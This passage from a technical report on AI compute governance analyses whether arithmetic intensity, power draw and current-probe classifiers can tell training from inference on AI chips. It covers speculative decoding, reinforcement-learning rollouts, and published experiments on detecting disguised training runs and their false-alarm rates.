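The two studies agree about attention. In NanoFlow's figures, attention for the requests being decoded has an arithmetic intensity of 7.9 and accounts for 64% of the bytes but only 1.3% of the operations. Recasens and colleagues looked at this part separately, while NanoFlow averaged it with everything else.

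The models also differ in cache size. None of the models Recasens and colleagues tested use grouped-query attention. Llama 2 7B stores about 524,000 bytes of cache per token alongside 13.4 GB of weights, while the 70B model stores only 328,000 bytes per token alongside 140 GB. Relative to the weights, the smaller model's cache is 17 times as large, so a 500-token context affects its intensity about as much as an 8,300-token context affects the larger model's. With the test's 128 requests, the combined formula gives Llama 2 7B an intensity of about 37 at 500 tokens, and no batch size could raise it above about 52 at that context length.

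The prompts in NanoFlow's passes contribute a lot of arithmetic, but its decoding has fairly high arithmetic intensity even without them. Zhu and colleagues put the largest decoding batch at roughly 1,024 requests, and the cache volume in their figures implies about 1,400 tokens of context per request. Decoding this batch alone would have an intensity of about 244, which is compute-bound on an A100 and memory-bound on an H100.

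Neither study covers the long contexts of coding agents. At those lengths, a model with ordinary grouped attention stays memory-bound during decoding no matter how many requests the operator batches together, so the conclusion of Recasens and colleagues fits coding agents better than NanoFlow's.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a compute-bound workload can leave the arithmetic units idle. Three common serving programs reached only 22–38% of the throughput limit set by the chips' arithmetic, mainly because they ran attention, matrix multiplication and communication one after another. NanoFlow splits each batch into smaller pieces and runs attention for one piece alongside matrix multiplication for another. This raised throughput to 68.5% of the limit, or about 180 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic per chip. The resulting MFU of about 57% is higher than that of any training run compared earlier,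 though a high MFU is easier to reach on an A100 than on newer chips. The overlap also removes the short swings between memory-bound and compute-bound phases that a monitor with a fast sensor might have used.

### Latent attention and experts spread over many chips

DeepSeek's latent attention can remove the limit that the cache puts on large batches, because it does far more arithmetic on each cached byte than grouped-query attention does.

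DeepSeek's *A Deep-Dive Into the New Flash MLA Kernel* (2025) also puts the intensity of its decoding attention at 256. An H800 running the kernel slows its clock to limit power, which lowers its practical peak from 990 to about 865 TFLOP/s and its ridge point to about 258. DeepSeek therefore classifies the attention as compute-bound, and its kernel reached 660 TFLOP/s. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, count the cached numbers more exactly and get 242, which is below the chip's rated ridge point of 295 and makes the same attention memory-bound. The disagreement makes little practical difference because, this close to the ridge point, the chip uses most of both its arithmetic capacity and its bandwidth. On an H20-3e, a version of the H20 with faster memory and a ridge point of 31, this attention is compute-bound by a wide margin.

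The intensity also depends on how the operator divides the work among chips. If eight chips each take an eighth of the query heads, each must still read the whole compressed cache, so the intensity falls from 242 to about 30. DeepSeek avoids this by giving each chip complete requests.

Meng and Pan propose a variant that lets the operator choose between two ways of calculating attention with the same weights. One uses the compressed cache and has an intensity of 242, and the other uses an expanded cache and has an intensity of 16. Both produce the same output, apart from rounding. On eight H20-3e chips, the low-intensity method generated 22–35% more tokens per second from a converted DeepSeek model. An operator could change a workload's intensity for ordinary commercial reasons, without changing the model, the users or the answers.

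The experts in DeepSeek's models are the other obstacle to decoding at high arithmetic intensity. Wide expert parallelism eases this by spreading the experts over dozens of chips. This leaves more memory on each chip for caches, which allows larger batches.

In the test that LMSYS reported in 2025, 72 H100s decoded 256 requests each, or 18,432 in total. Each token used 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert received 576 tokens per pass. The formula from *SonicMoE* gives an intensity of about 460 in 16-bit format, or 930 in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek's experts use. Each figure is above the H100's ridge point for its format, so even the expert layers were compute-bound.

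Over the whole pass, each chip read about 63 GB (36 GB of cache and 27 GB of weights) and performed about 28 trillion operations, an intensity of roughly 440 operations per byte, compared with 8 for Llama 3 70B with eight requests. At full speed, reading the data and doing the arithmetic would each have taken about 19 milliseconds, but the actual passes took about 92. Much of the difference probably came from communication and from chips waiting for those with the busiest experts, since LMSYS found that balancing the load made decoding 2.5 times faster. As in training, waiting lowered utilisation but left the intensity high.

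### Decoding at close to training's arithmetic rate

The MFU of decoding can be calculated from published throughput figures and compared with that of training. In DeepSeek-V3 and R1, multiplying by the weights takes about 74 billion operations per token. An H100 in the LMSYS test produced 2,785 tokens per second, so it performed about 206 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic. Dividing by its 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s gives an MFU of 10%.

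The following table repeats this calculation for other systems. The GB200 figures come from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025). MFU is relative to the peak rate for the experts' number format, which is 8-bit except in the last row. The last column adds the arithmetic of attention on the compressed cache. A hardware counter would also count these operations, but many of them come from the method of calculation and are not strictly required by the model's mathematics.

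| Decoding system | Chip | Output tokens/s per chip | Useful TFLOP/s | MFU | TFLOP/s with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service, February 2025 | H800 | 1,850 | 137 | 7% | 294 |
| LMSYS, May 2025 | H100 | 2,785 | 206 | 10% | 301 |
| Ant Group, September 2025 | H20 | 714 | 53 | 18% | 103 |
| LMSYS, September 2025, 8-bit experts | GB200 | 9,087 | 672 | 13% | 981 |
| LMSYS, September 2025, 4-bit experts | GB200 | 13,386 | 991 | 10% | 1,446 |

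In NVIDIA's benchmarks, training DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit format reached 368 TFLOP/s per GPU on H100s (19% MFU) and 1,048 on GB200s (21% MFU). Decoding on a GB200 thus did 95% as much useful arithmetic per second as training on the same chip with 4-bit experts, and 64% as much with 8-bit experts.

These LMSYS results come from tests with a constant supply of requests and 2,000-token inputs. DeepSeek's real service, which had longer contexts and a varying number of users, reached only 37% of the training benchmark's rate on a similar chip. But training benchmarks are also faster than many real training runs, such as Beam's.

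The comparison weakens the case for any test based on how busy the arithmetic units are. The chip can read at most 8 TB per second, so the rate including attention in the last row of the table implies an intensity of at least 181 FLOP per byte. NVIDIA's training benchmark on the same chip implies a lower minimum, 131. The true intensity of training is probably much higher, but a verifier would have to measure the memory traffic to find that out.

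### Speculative decoding step by step

With *speculative decoding*, each request brings several guessed tokens to a pass, and the main model checks them all at once.

1. A cheap method guesses the next k tokens. It may be a much smaller model or a reduced version of the main one.
2. The main model processes the last confirmed token and all k guesses in a single pass. At each position, it calculates which token it would have chosen next.
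3. The software compares the guesses with the main model's choices from left to right. It accepts every guess up to the first disagreement and replaces the wrong guess with the main model's own choice. If all k guesses were right, the pass also supplies one further token.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat" and the four guesses are "sat on the sofa", while the main model would have written "sat on the mat". The pass then yields four tokens, made up of the three accepted guesses and the correction "mat". Ordinary decoding would have needed four passes for the same text. Ha and Kim explain that when a service picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a slightly more complicated acceptance rule leaves those probabilities unchanged.

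The number of tokens per pass depends on the acceptance rate r, the probability that a guess is right if all the guesses before it were. The pass always yields one token. It yields a second with probability r, a third with probability r², and so on, which gives an expected total of:

1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ = (1 − rᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − r)

With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 0.8, the expected yield is 3.4 tokens per pass.

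This formula fits Ant Group's measurements well. Zhang and colleagues report yields of 1.8–1.9 tokens with one guess, 2.4–2.7 with two and 2.9–3.3 with three. For acceptance rates between 0.8 and 0.9, the formula gives 1.8–1.9, 2.4–2.7 and 3.0–3.4.

Acceptance rates vary with the source of the guesses. Tiwari and colleagues generate guesses with a copy of the main model whose weights and cache are compressed to 4 bits. More than 90% of these guesses are accepted, and decoding is up to 2.5 times faster. The method is designed for long contexts, where a separate small model guesses badly and reading the cache takes most of the time. Ha and Kim work with models that run each token through the same layers several times. They use the result of an early round as the guess and check it with the final round, and they report acceptance rates of 92% and 94% for two such models.

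### What guessing does to intensity

In a checking pass, the chip performs k + 1 times as many operations per request as in ordinary decoding, but it reads the weights and the cache only once. The intensity therefore rises about (k + 1)-fold. Generating the guesses lowers the overall intensity slightly. For example, when a model with one billion weights makes four guesses for a single user of Llama 3 70B, it adds about 8 GB of reads and lowers the intensity from 5.7 to 5.4.

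Unlike batching, speculative decoding also raises the intensity of attention, because all the tokens of a request use the same cache. This raises the maximum intensity that batching can reach. With four guessed tokens, the maximum for Llama 3 70B at a context length of 8,192 tokens rises from 60 to about 300, just above the H100's ridge point.

The next table shows how many simultaneous requests make the decoding of Llama 3 70B compute-bound.

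| Chip | Context (tokens) | One token per request | With four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 8,192 | 83 | 8 |
| H200 | 1,024 | 390 | 45 |
| H200 | 8,192 | never | 110 |
| H100 | 1,024 | 950 | 67 |
| H100 | 8,192 | never | several thousand |

A chat service could easily have 67 requests in progress on one copy of a model. With four guesses in speculative decoding, that many short conversations can make an H100 compute-bound without any offline work or prompt processing. An H20 needs only eight requests.

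Some of this arithmetic goes to waste. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, the main model processes five positions for every 3.4 tokens it outputs, so it does about 1.5 times as many operations per token as in ordinary decoding, but only 30% as many weight reads. A verifier who estimated the number of tokens from an operation count would overestimate it by half, while one who used memory traffic would underestimate it by more than two-thirds.

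Speculative decoding raises arithmetic intensity less for mixture-of-experts models serving few users, because the guessed tokens mostly use different experts, just as separate requests do. Once the batch is large enough to activate every expert, extra tokens require no additional weight reads.

### Guessing competes with batching

Batching and speculative decoding both use the arithmetic capacity that memory-bound decoding leaves idle. If a large batch already uses all of that capacity, checking more guessed tokens makes each pass take longer.

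In Ant Group's tests on H20s, increasing the number of guesses from one to three raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one request per chip, but lowered it from 675 to 554 with 32 requests per chip. The change doubled the number of positions in each pass. Calculated from these figures and the average yields, each pass took about 1.4 times as long with one request and about twice as long with 32, as expected if arithmetic was the limit in the second case. This is good evidence that Ant Group's two slower services, which run at least 32 requests per chip, are compute-bound in decoding.

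Meng and Pan predict a similar loss for latent attention on an H800. Processing two tokens per request instead of one would raise the intensity of attention from 242 to 484, well past the ridge point. At 8,192 tokens of context, each attention step would take 4.6 microseconds instead of 2.8, so the chip would process only 1.22 times as many tokens per second.

An operator who wants low cost therefore adds guesses or requests until arithmetic and memory traffic take about the same time. Ant Group did this with 12 requests per chip and two guesses each for its fastest service, and 32 or 48 requests per chip and one guess each for its slower ones. Competition thus pushes decoding towards the ridge point, where the intensity cue is least reliable. Small batches at services that promise very fast answers limit this push, as do long contexts, which keep the intensity of ordinary attention low.

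Under compute accounting, low arithmetic intensity would still rule out training on chips that decode long contexts with ordinary attention or serve a few users at a time without speculative decoding. But improvements in serving software would shrink that group over time, even if no operator tried to evade the agreement.

### Multi-token prediction in production

DeepSeek's family of models most often gets its guesses from *multi-token prediction*. During training, the developer adds a small module that learns to predict the token after the next one. During inference, the module's predictions serve as guesses, so the operator does not need a separate small model.

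All three of Ant Group's services use speculative decoding. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) tested it on prompts of about 128,000 tokens and found that it made answers 1.87 times faster for each user, with almost the same total output per chip. The operator used the extra arithmetic to speed up each answer instead of serving more people, but both choices raise arithmetic intensity.

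Acceptance rates in new systems can change quickly. PyTorch, the machine-learning library project, describes work on serving DeepSeek-V4 between April and June 2026. A one-line correction to a number format raised the acceptance rate from 0.57 to 0.70 in one run. With four guesses, this would increase the tokens per pass from 2.2 to 2.8 under the formula above. The improvement would not change the intensity, because each checking pass would still use the same number of operations and bytes.

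Longer guesses were also in use by late 2026. One setup in Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on NVIDIA's Rubin chips and guesses six tokens at a time, so each pass processes seven tokens per request. A large 4-bit matrix multiplication on Rubin needs about 455 tokens to become compute-bound, which would take 65 such requests. This model's experts would need more requests because each expert receives only some of the tokens.

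### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models generate text much as diffusion image generators make images. They start with a block of blank or random tokens and improve the whole block over several passes, rather than working strictly from left to right. Each pass processes every position in the block, including those the model has already settled.

If a model the size of Llama 3 70B worked on blocks of 32 tokens and kept a KV cache for the preceding 8,192 tokens, a single request would have an intensity of about 36, compared with 1.1 in ordinary decoding. Ten requests would be enough to make an H100 compute-bound, and larger blocks would reduce the number of requests needed. Some diffusion models cannot reuse a cache, because every token can change the representation of every other. They process the entire text in every pass, so their generation has the same matrix shapes as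 prefill throughout.

A model that uses speculative decoding can also decode one token at a time, so an agreement could in principle require operators to switch speculative decoding off on monitored chips. Diffusion models have no such slower mode, so if they became common, a verifier would have to either accept high-intensity generation as normal or exclude these models from permitted use.

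## Reinforcement learning runs that spend much of their time generating

Premise 4 is that a training run consists mostly of compute-bound training steps. This holds for *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. In this stage, the model writes its own training text. Each weight update is still compute-bound, but the run can spend most of its time decoding.

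### One cycle

*TAILROLL* (2026) divides the cycle into four phases.

1. **Generating rollouts.** The model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. In one stage of Beam's training, a batch had 512 tasks with eight rollouts each. The chips process the prompts in a short compute-bound prefill and then decode, which is memory-bound unless the batch is large and the contexts are short.
2. **Scoring.** Software checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on a program, often on ordinary processors. For tasks without a clear right answer, a second language model acts as judge. Reading a finished answer is prefill, so a judge that writes only a short verdict does mostly compute-bound work.
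3. **Updating the weights.** In GRPO, a common method, the software compares each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same prompt. The update then makes better-than-average answers more probable. The forward and backward passes are compute-bound, as in pretraining.
4. **Sending the new weights** to the generating chips. This takes network capacity but almost no arithmetic. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, needed 9 seconds to send the 61 GB of a 32-billion-weight model over a fast link and 30 seconds over a slower one.

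### Long answers and stragglers

In a synchronous run, the update can't start until the last answer in the batch is finished, and a few answers are much longer than the rest. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that three-quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the limit. Adding chips doesn't help much, because each token of a long answer depends on the one before. Developers are also reluctant to discard the long answers, which *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most valuable for learning to reason.

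As the short answers finish, the batch shrinks and the arithmetic intensity falls. Suppose four H100s start generating 128 answers with Llama 3 70B. When each context is about 1,000 tokens, the combined formula gives an intensity of 100 FLOP per byte. With 16 answers left at 8,192 tokens each, the intensity is 14. With one answer left at 32,768 tokens, it is 1.5.

This last phase can take up much of the time. In traces from *BatchGen* (2026), the final eight or fewer answers, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took 30–80% of the rollout time and left at most half an answer per chip on average. In *History Rhymes* (2025), He, Li and colleagues monitored 64 chips and found that the first to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. The problem also tends to grow during a run. When they trained a 32-billion-weight model, the average answer lengthened from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320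 updates.

Developers have strong reasons to fix this, and some fixes raise arithmetic intensity. For example, He et al. use speculative decoding, with the model's earlier answers to the same prompt serving as guesses.

### How much of the time goes to generation

The table shows the share of each cycle that synchronous systems spent generating.

| Study | Model size (weights) | Chips | Length limit (tokens) | Time spent generating |
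|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, *RollPacker* | 14 billion | 32 H800 | 16,000 | 66–72% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion | – | 16,000 | 84–91% |
| He and colleagues | 32 billion | – | 32,000 or more | over 95% |
| Hu and colleagues | 32 billion | 64 H800 | – | 65% |
| Hu and colleagues | 32 billion | 128 H800 | – | 73% |
| Gao and colleagues, *RollArt* | 8 billion | 32 H800 | 32,000 | 54% |

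The share of time spent generating rises with the length of the answers. It also rose when Hu and colleagues doubled the number of chips, probably because extra chips speed up the update more than the generation of the longest answer. The low figure in the last row comes from software-engineering tasks, where starting the test environments took 15% of the time and the update took 23%.

All of these studies promote faster systems, so the researchers had some incentive to choose baselines that generate slowly. But the figures come from several groups using different software, and even in the lowest, generation takes more than half the time.

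### Separate chips for generating and updating

In an *asynchronous* run, one group of chips generates continuously while another updates the weights using whatever answers are ready. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that will not start a fully asynchronous run unless the two groups are separate. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same arrangement, chosen because waiting for the slowest rollout would have left most of the chips idle.

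Most of the chips in such a run do only inference. The asynchronous tests in *RollArt* used 96 of 128 chips for generation, or 75%. In a production run on more than 3,000 chips, Alibaba used five generating chips for every updating chip, so 83% were generating. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a maximum of 8,576 chips for generation and 1,920 for updates, or 82% for generation. In Alibaba's run, even the updating chips spent up to 62% of a cycle waiting for enough finished answers.

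Asynchronous generation has a steadier intensity than synchronous generation, because new prompts can replace finished ones. It also adds some prefill, because the KV caches of unfinished answers were produced by the old weights and are out of date when new weights arrive. Beam's system let the model finish its current turn with the old cache and then recalculated the whole context. Hu and colleagues avoid the recalculation by keeping older versions of the model on some chips until those versions finish their answers.

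Recalculating the caches probably has a modest effect on intensity. If four H100s are decoding 64 answers with Llama 3 70B at 8,192 tokens of context, recalculating all the caches takes about 20 seconds at full speed. Doing this every ten minutes would raise the average intensity from 33 to about 43 FLOP per byte, assuming decoding uses the full memory bandwidth.

### Rollouts with many turns

Agentic rollouts can contain much more prefill, because each tool result or web page is new input. In data from one day of a Microsoft AI training run, the median software-engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns, while the median competitive-programming rollout took 34 minutes and a single turn (Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*).

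*RollArt* compared two H800s with six H20s, which cost about the same. Together, the H800s have 2.2 times the arithmetic rate of the H20s, while the H20s have 3.6 times the bandwidth. On a game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s needed as little as 53% of the H20s' time. They would have needed 45% if arithmetic had been the only limit, so this workload was close to compute-bound. On mathematical problems with fewer than five turns, the H20s needed 49–79% of the H800s' time, which suggests that memory bandwidth was the main limit.

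Premise 4 therefore fails most clearly for runs with long chains of reasoning and few turns. In runs with many short turns, prefill may make the generating chips look compute-bound, and the intensity cue would then label them "training".

### Reinforcement learning's share of training

A verifier could ignore reinforcement learning if it were a small part of training. It was small for one Indian developer, whose final reinforcement learning run took 763 of about 53,000 chip-hours (1.4%), according to *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026).

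Beam is at the other extreme. Its pretraining took about 135,000 chip-days. Its reinforcement learning ran for roughly four weeks on up to about 10,500 chips, or at most about 294,000 chip-days, assuming it used the maximum number throughout. In that case, about 56% of the chip time across both stages went to generating rollouts. Reflection reports that the model was still improving with more reinforcement learning.

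The best figures for the largest companies are outside estimates. Lambert reproduces one from SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In it, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of all their computing between early 2024 and late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other post-training rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections, and the estimate does not separate rollouts from updates. Even if the estimate is off by a wide margin, most of these companies' training compute no longer goes to pretraining.

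A company can also skip pretraining by starting from a published model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a coding model that was built on Kimi K2.5 and used 85% of its total compute for additional training and reinforcement learning. The figure combines the two, and the additional training may be ordinary compute-bound work.

### What a monitor would see over an hour

Suppose a reinforcement learning run on H100s spends 75% of its chip time generating tokens and 25% training once on each of them. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so generation accounts for 75% of the time but only about 25% of the operations.

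Suppose also that decoding has an intensity of 33 FLOP per byte, as it does when 64 answers are being generated at once, and that the update has an intensity of 2,000 FLOP per byte and runs at 40% of the chip's peak. The other figures follow from these assumptions.

| | Generating | Updating | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chip time | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Share of operations | 25% | 75% | 100% |
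| Arithmetic intensity (FLOP per byte) | 33 | 2,000 | 126 |
| Share of peak arithmetic | 4% | 40% | 13% |
| Share of peak memory bandwidth | 40% | 6% | 31% |

The average intensity of 126 is well below the H100's ridge point of 295, so a simple test would label the whole run "inference". The average utilisation of 13% falls within the 5–20% MFU range that Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the cost of AI models, assumes for reinforcement learning. For pretraining, it assumes 15–35%.

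Idle time from stragglers would lower the utilisation but leave the average intensity at 126. A smaller batch would lower both. If it reduced the decoding intensity to 14, the average would be 55.

The verifier's readings also depend on how the operator arranges the chips. In a synchronous run that uses the same chips for both phases, every chip has an hourly average of about 126. *SortedRL* (2026) gives a typical rollout phase of 15–20 minutes for a 32-billion-weight model, so an hour would cover two or three cycles. Readings taken every minute would show long stretches at 33 and shorter ones near 2,000. In an asynchronous run, three-quarters of the chips would stay near 33 and the rest near 2,000, however often the verifier took readings. An inspector who saw only the larger group could not distinguish it from a service with 64 users.

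### Whether rollouts count as training

Arithmetic intensity can help show what a chip is doing, but an agreement has to define which activities count as training. Scher and Thiergart use a limit on pretraining compute as their main example, and they warn that future agreements may need to cover post-training or inference. The EU AI Act also depends on a definition of training, because it places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari points out that regulators cannot independently check the figures developers report.

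A narrow definition of training counts only the forward and backward passes that produce weight updates. Rollouts are then inference, so a verifier is right to rule out the generating chips because of their low arithmetic intensity. The verifier then only has to identify the chips computing updates, although arithmetic intensity cannot distinguish them from chips doing prefill.

This definition is weak because it exempts most of the chips in a run like Beam's and gives operators a reason to move work into the exempt part. A developer could generate a hundred answers to each prompt and train only on the best few, which would greatly increase the generation behind each update without adding to the total the definition counts.

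**A broad definition** counts everything done to produce the new model, including generating rollouts and running judge models. In the example, counting rollouts raises the number of operations by only a third. A run whose updates took 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then slightly exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But counting rollouts makes the total in chip-hours four times as large. The choice of definition therefore matters much more for compute accounting, which uses chip-hours, than for a limit in FLOP.

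Under the broad definition, low arithmetic intensity no longer shows that a chip isn't being used for training, because decoding for a rollout can have the same intensity as decoding for a customer. The verifier would have to find out where the generated text goes, or whether the chips generating it keep receiving new weights.

Even a broad definition may not settle the matter. Cursor trains its Composer model on real interactions with its users and releases an improved version several times a day. The same decoding pass serves a paying customer and produces training data, so whoever writes the definition would have to decide whether such a pass counts as training, permitted use or both.

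## What monitoring experiments have found

Premise 5 is that a verifier can observe the difference between compute-bound training and memory-bound inference. In the most direct test of arithmetic intensity, a third of the inference workloads looked like training. Classifiers in experiments published in 2026 identified the work on AI chips with accuracies of 97% or more, which seems to support the premise, but they relied largely on the timing of a training step.

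### What a verifier can read

NVIDIA's chips report two utilisation figures through a standard software library, but neither counts operations or bytes. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines the first as the share of time the chip was running any program, and the second as the share of time its main memory was being read or written.

Profiling counters come closer to measuring arithmetic intensity. NVIDIA documents one for the share of cycles in which the matrix-multiplying units are active and another for memory activity. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by the chip's ridge point gives a rough estimate of intensity, but it can be far too high. *HAWK* (2026) reports 35% matrix activity and 62% memory activity during one large multiplication on a chip decoding 32 requests at a time. These figures imply an intensity of more than half the ridge point, but a 16-bit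 multiplication with 32 tokens has an intensity of about 32 FLOP per byte, a fifth of the A100's ridge point and a ninth of the H100's. Padding, which also inflated the decoding measurements on an H100 NVL, could explain part of the gap.

A full profiler can count operations and bytes more accurately, but it slows the chip. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200–5,300% for the profiler in an earlier study, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours.

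Power draw is a better indicator of workload on some chips than on others. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI accelerators, found that A100s and H100s drew 50–60% of their rated power in decoding. AMD's MI300 drew 80%, and Cerebras' chip drew as much in decoding as in prefill. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) also measured low power on A100s and H100s serving language models, and attributed it to memory-bound decoding. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found nearly constant power across prefill and decoding on a laptop chip and a small embedded one, because moving data uses so much of their power.

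A verifier who knows the chip can allow for these differences, but average power also falls when a chip is idle. An idle H100 draws about 20% of its rated power, so one that trained at full power half the time and sat idle the rest would average 60%, about the same as an H100 that decodes continuously.

A verifier can measure supply current with its own sensor instead of relying on the chip's counters. In these experiments, the sensor was a coil around the chip's power cable. The coil responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure the steady level or the difference in average power between prefill and decoding.

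### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine quantities once a second: core and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. They made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA chips, from a laptop model to the B200, totalling about 117 chip-hours. Training accounted for 867 runs, about half of them disguised, and inference for 352. The other 185 included physics simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

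The classifier is a *random forest*, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a 30-second window contains training. The trees use 166 statistics, such as averages and measures of variation and repeating patterns, calculated from the nine readings. The forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows (its *recall*) and 3.06% of the others (its *false-positive rate*).

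Those tests used new runs, but the forest could have been trained on other runs of the same workload. When Rahman and Tajdari held out whole workloads, using only undisguised data, its accuracy averaged 97.6%. After training on eight chip models, it classified at least 99.4% of undisguised work correctly on the ninth.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested how well arithmetic intensity alone distinguishes training from other workloads. They plotted 286 non-training configurations and a set of training runs on a roofline chart for an H100 NVL. Of the non-training configurations, 101 (35%) fell within training's range of intensity. Prefill in 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly. Image classifiers entered the range at larger batch sizes, and some newer image models did so with a single image. Decoding stayed memory-bound. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the roofline alone is not enough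 to detect training.

They chose these configurations as difficult cases, so 35% is not an estimate of how much of real inference looks like training. The language models were also versions of GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. But the result agrees with the calculations for larger models, since low intensity identified decoding but high intensity was not unique to training.

The version of the classifier meant for deployment therefore relies on how the readings vary over time, such as whether they repeat at regular intervals, to tell training from inference. On machines with several chips, it also learned the pattern of communication that accompanies forward and backward passes.

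Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to remain a useful sign of training, because a training step takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. But a verifier who sees only power and utilisation does not know the number of tokens, and prefill on three times as many tokens would take about as much energy as the training step.

The inference data may also have been too easy to distinguish from training. It included image classification, speech recognition and a diffusion image generator, some of which can be compute-bound. Most of it was language-model inference, but the paper's description of the runs mentions neither prefill-only work nor very large batches. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once as a gap in their data. The 3.06% false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of the rate for a prefill pool or a busy decoding pool.

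The tests of disguised training covered 20 families of strategy. The classifier detected all training disguised with strategies it had been trained on. When one family at a time was left out of the classifier's training data, average detection was 92%, and detection fell below 90% for five families. Detection was lowest, at 43–87%, when the person designing the disguise had studied the previous version of the classifier. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it for every strategy, but no run used more than eight chips.

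### A current probe on one chip

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes an experiment on a single H200, using a probe that took about 10 million readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp made five-second recordings of 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and of 25 non-AI workloads. They trained each model in three ways: by changing all the weights, by low-rank adaptation, and by processing several small batches before each update.

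Their classifier also uses random forests, first to separate AI from other work and then to separate training from inference. It was right 97% of the time on models the forests had not seen, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. Accuracy was still 95% at a lower sampling rate of about 38,000 readings a second.

The gap in intensity between training and decoding can't explain any of this accuracy, because the inference recordings contained no decoding. They consisted of prefill-like forward passes on the same amount of text as the training recordings, which for most models was eight passages of 512 tokens. By the earlier count for a layer of Llama 3 70B, prefill on 4,096 tokens has an intensity of about 1,600 FLOP per byte, while a training step on the same text, including an Adam update, averages about 570. The models in the experiment were smaller, but training would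 still have the lower intensity, because the update adds many bytes and hardly any operations. The inference recordings therefore probably had the higher intensity, and a verifier who took higher intensity as a sign of training would have ranked the two classes in the wrong order.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update distinguished training most clearly, because the current is quieter and varies at lower frequencies during the update than during the forward and backward passes. The classifier was recognising training by a memory-bound step that interrupts compute-bound work. Its 30 features ignore the absolute size of the current, so they could not have measured a difference in average power.

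This signature could be much fainter in a large run. A single H200 takes tens of milliseconds to update a model with 14 billion weights. If 1,000 H200s split the update of a 70-billion-weight model, each would move about 2 GB, which takes less than half a millisecond. The classifier measures changes in the current over periods of 2 milliseconds, so it could miss such a short dip. Chips in a large run also wait for each other around the update, which might produce a longer dip instead, but an experiment on one chip cannot test this.

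Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training. For each one, the classifier learned from the other three and was then tested on the one left out. It detected training at least 99% of the time for three of the disguises and 48–88% of the time for the fourth. A separate test for the dip at the update raised the fourth figure to 98–100%.

### Honest prefill flagged as training

In another experiment, Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The recordings include declared inference, undisguised training, and training that was disguised or hidden among the inference, all with one small model of 168 million weights. Kimpson also rebuilt two forests from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. The original forest was fitted only to recordings of undisguised work, while the *hardened* forest was also fitted to recordings of disguised training. The table gives the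 share of windows in Kimpson's own recordings that each forest flagged as training.

| Recording | Original forest | Hardened forest |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decoding | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Two of the three hidden runs | 100% | 100% |
| The remaining hidden run | 0% | 100% |

The hardened forest caught the hidden training run that the original had missed, but it also classified every window of honest prefill as training. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference examples resembled prefill, and their disguises were meant to make training look like those examples. Learning to recognise the disguises probably moved the decision boundary far enough to put genuine prefill on the training side. Neither forest mistook decoding for training, although neither had been trained on examples of decoding.

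The error is easy to overlook in an average. Kimpson had five times as many decoding windows as prefill windows, so the hardened forest flagged only 16.7% of declared inference overall, which was within Kimpson's limit of 20%.

The result is limited because the prefill came from a single 14-minute run and the rebuilt forests were less accurate than the published ones, at 91% instead of 97% on the original recordings. Kimpson sampled the current more slowly and used 25 features instead of 30. But a verifier would expect this failure because prefill and training have matching intensities, and it was not apparent from either forest's results on its original data.

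### How many alarms would be correct

A classifier's usefulness also depends on how common training is. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of flagged windows contained training, but their error rates imply that about 54% of all windows did. Training might be far less common in a data centre that mostly serves users. The table applies their recall of 98.9% and false-positive rate of 3.06% to 10,000 windows.

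| Windows that contain training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 5,341 | 141 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

If 1% of windows contain training, only about one alarm in four is correct. Classifying each of 1,000 chips every 30 seconds would produce about 87,000 false alarms a day.

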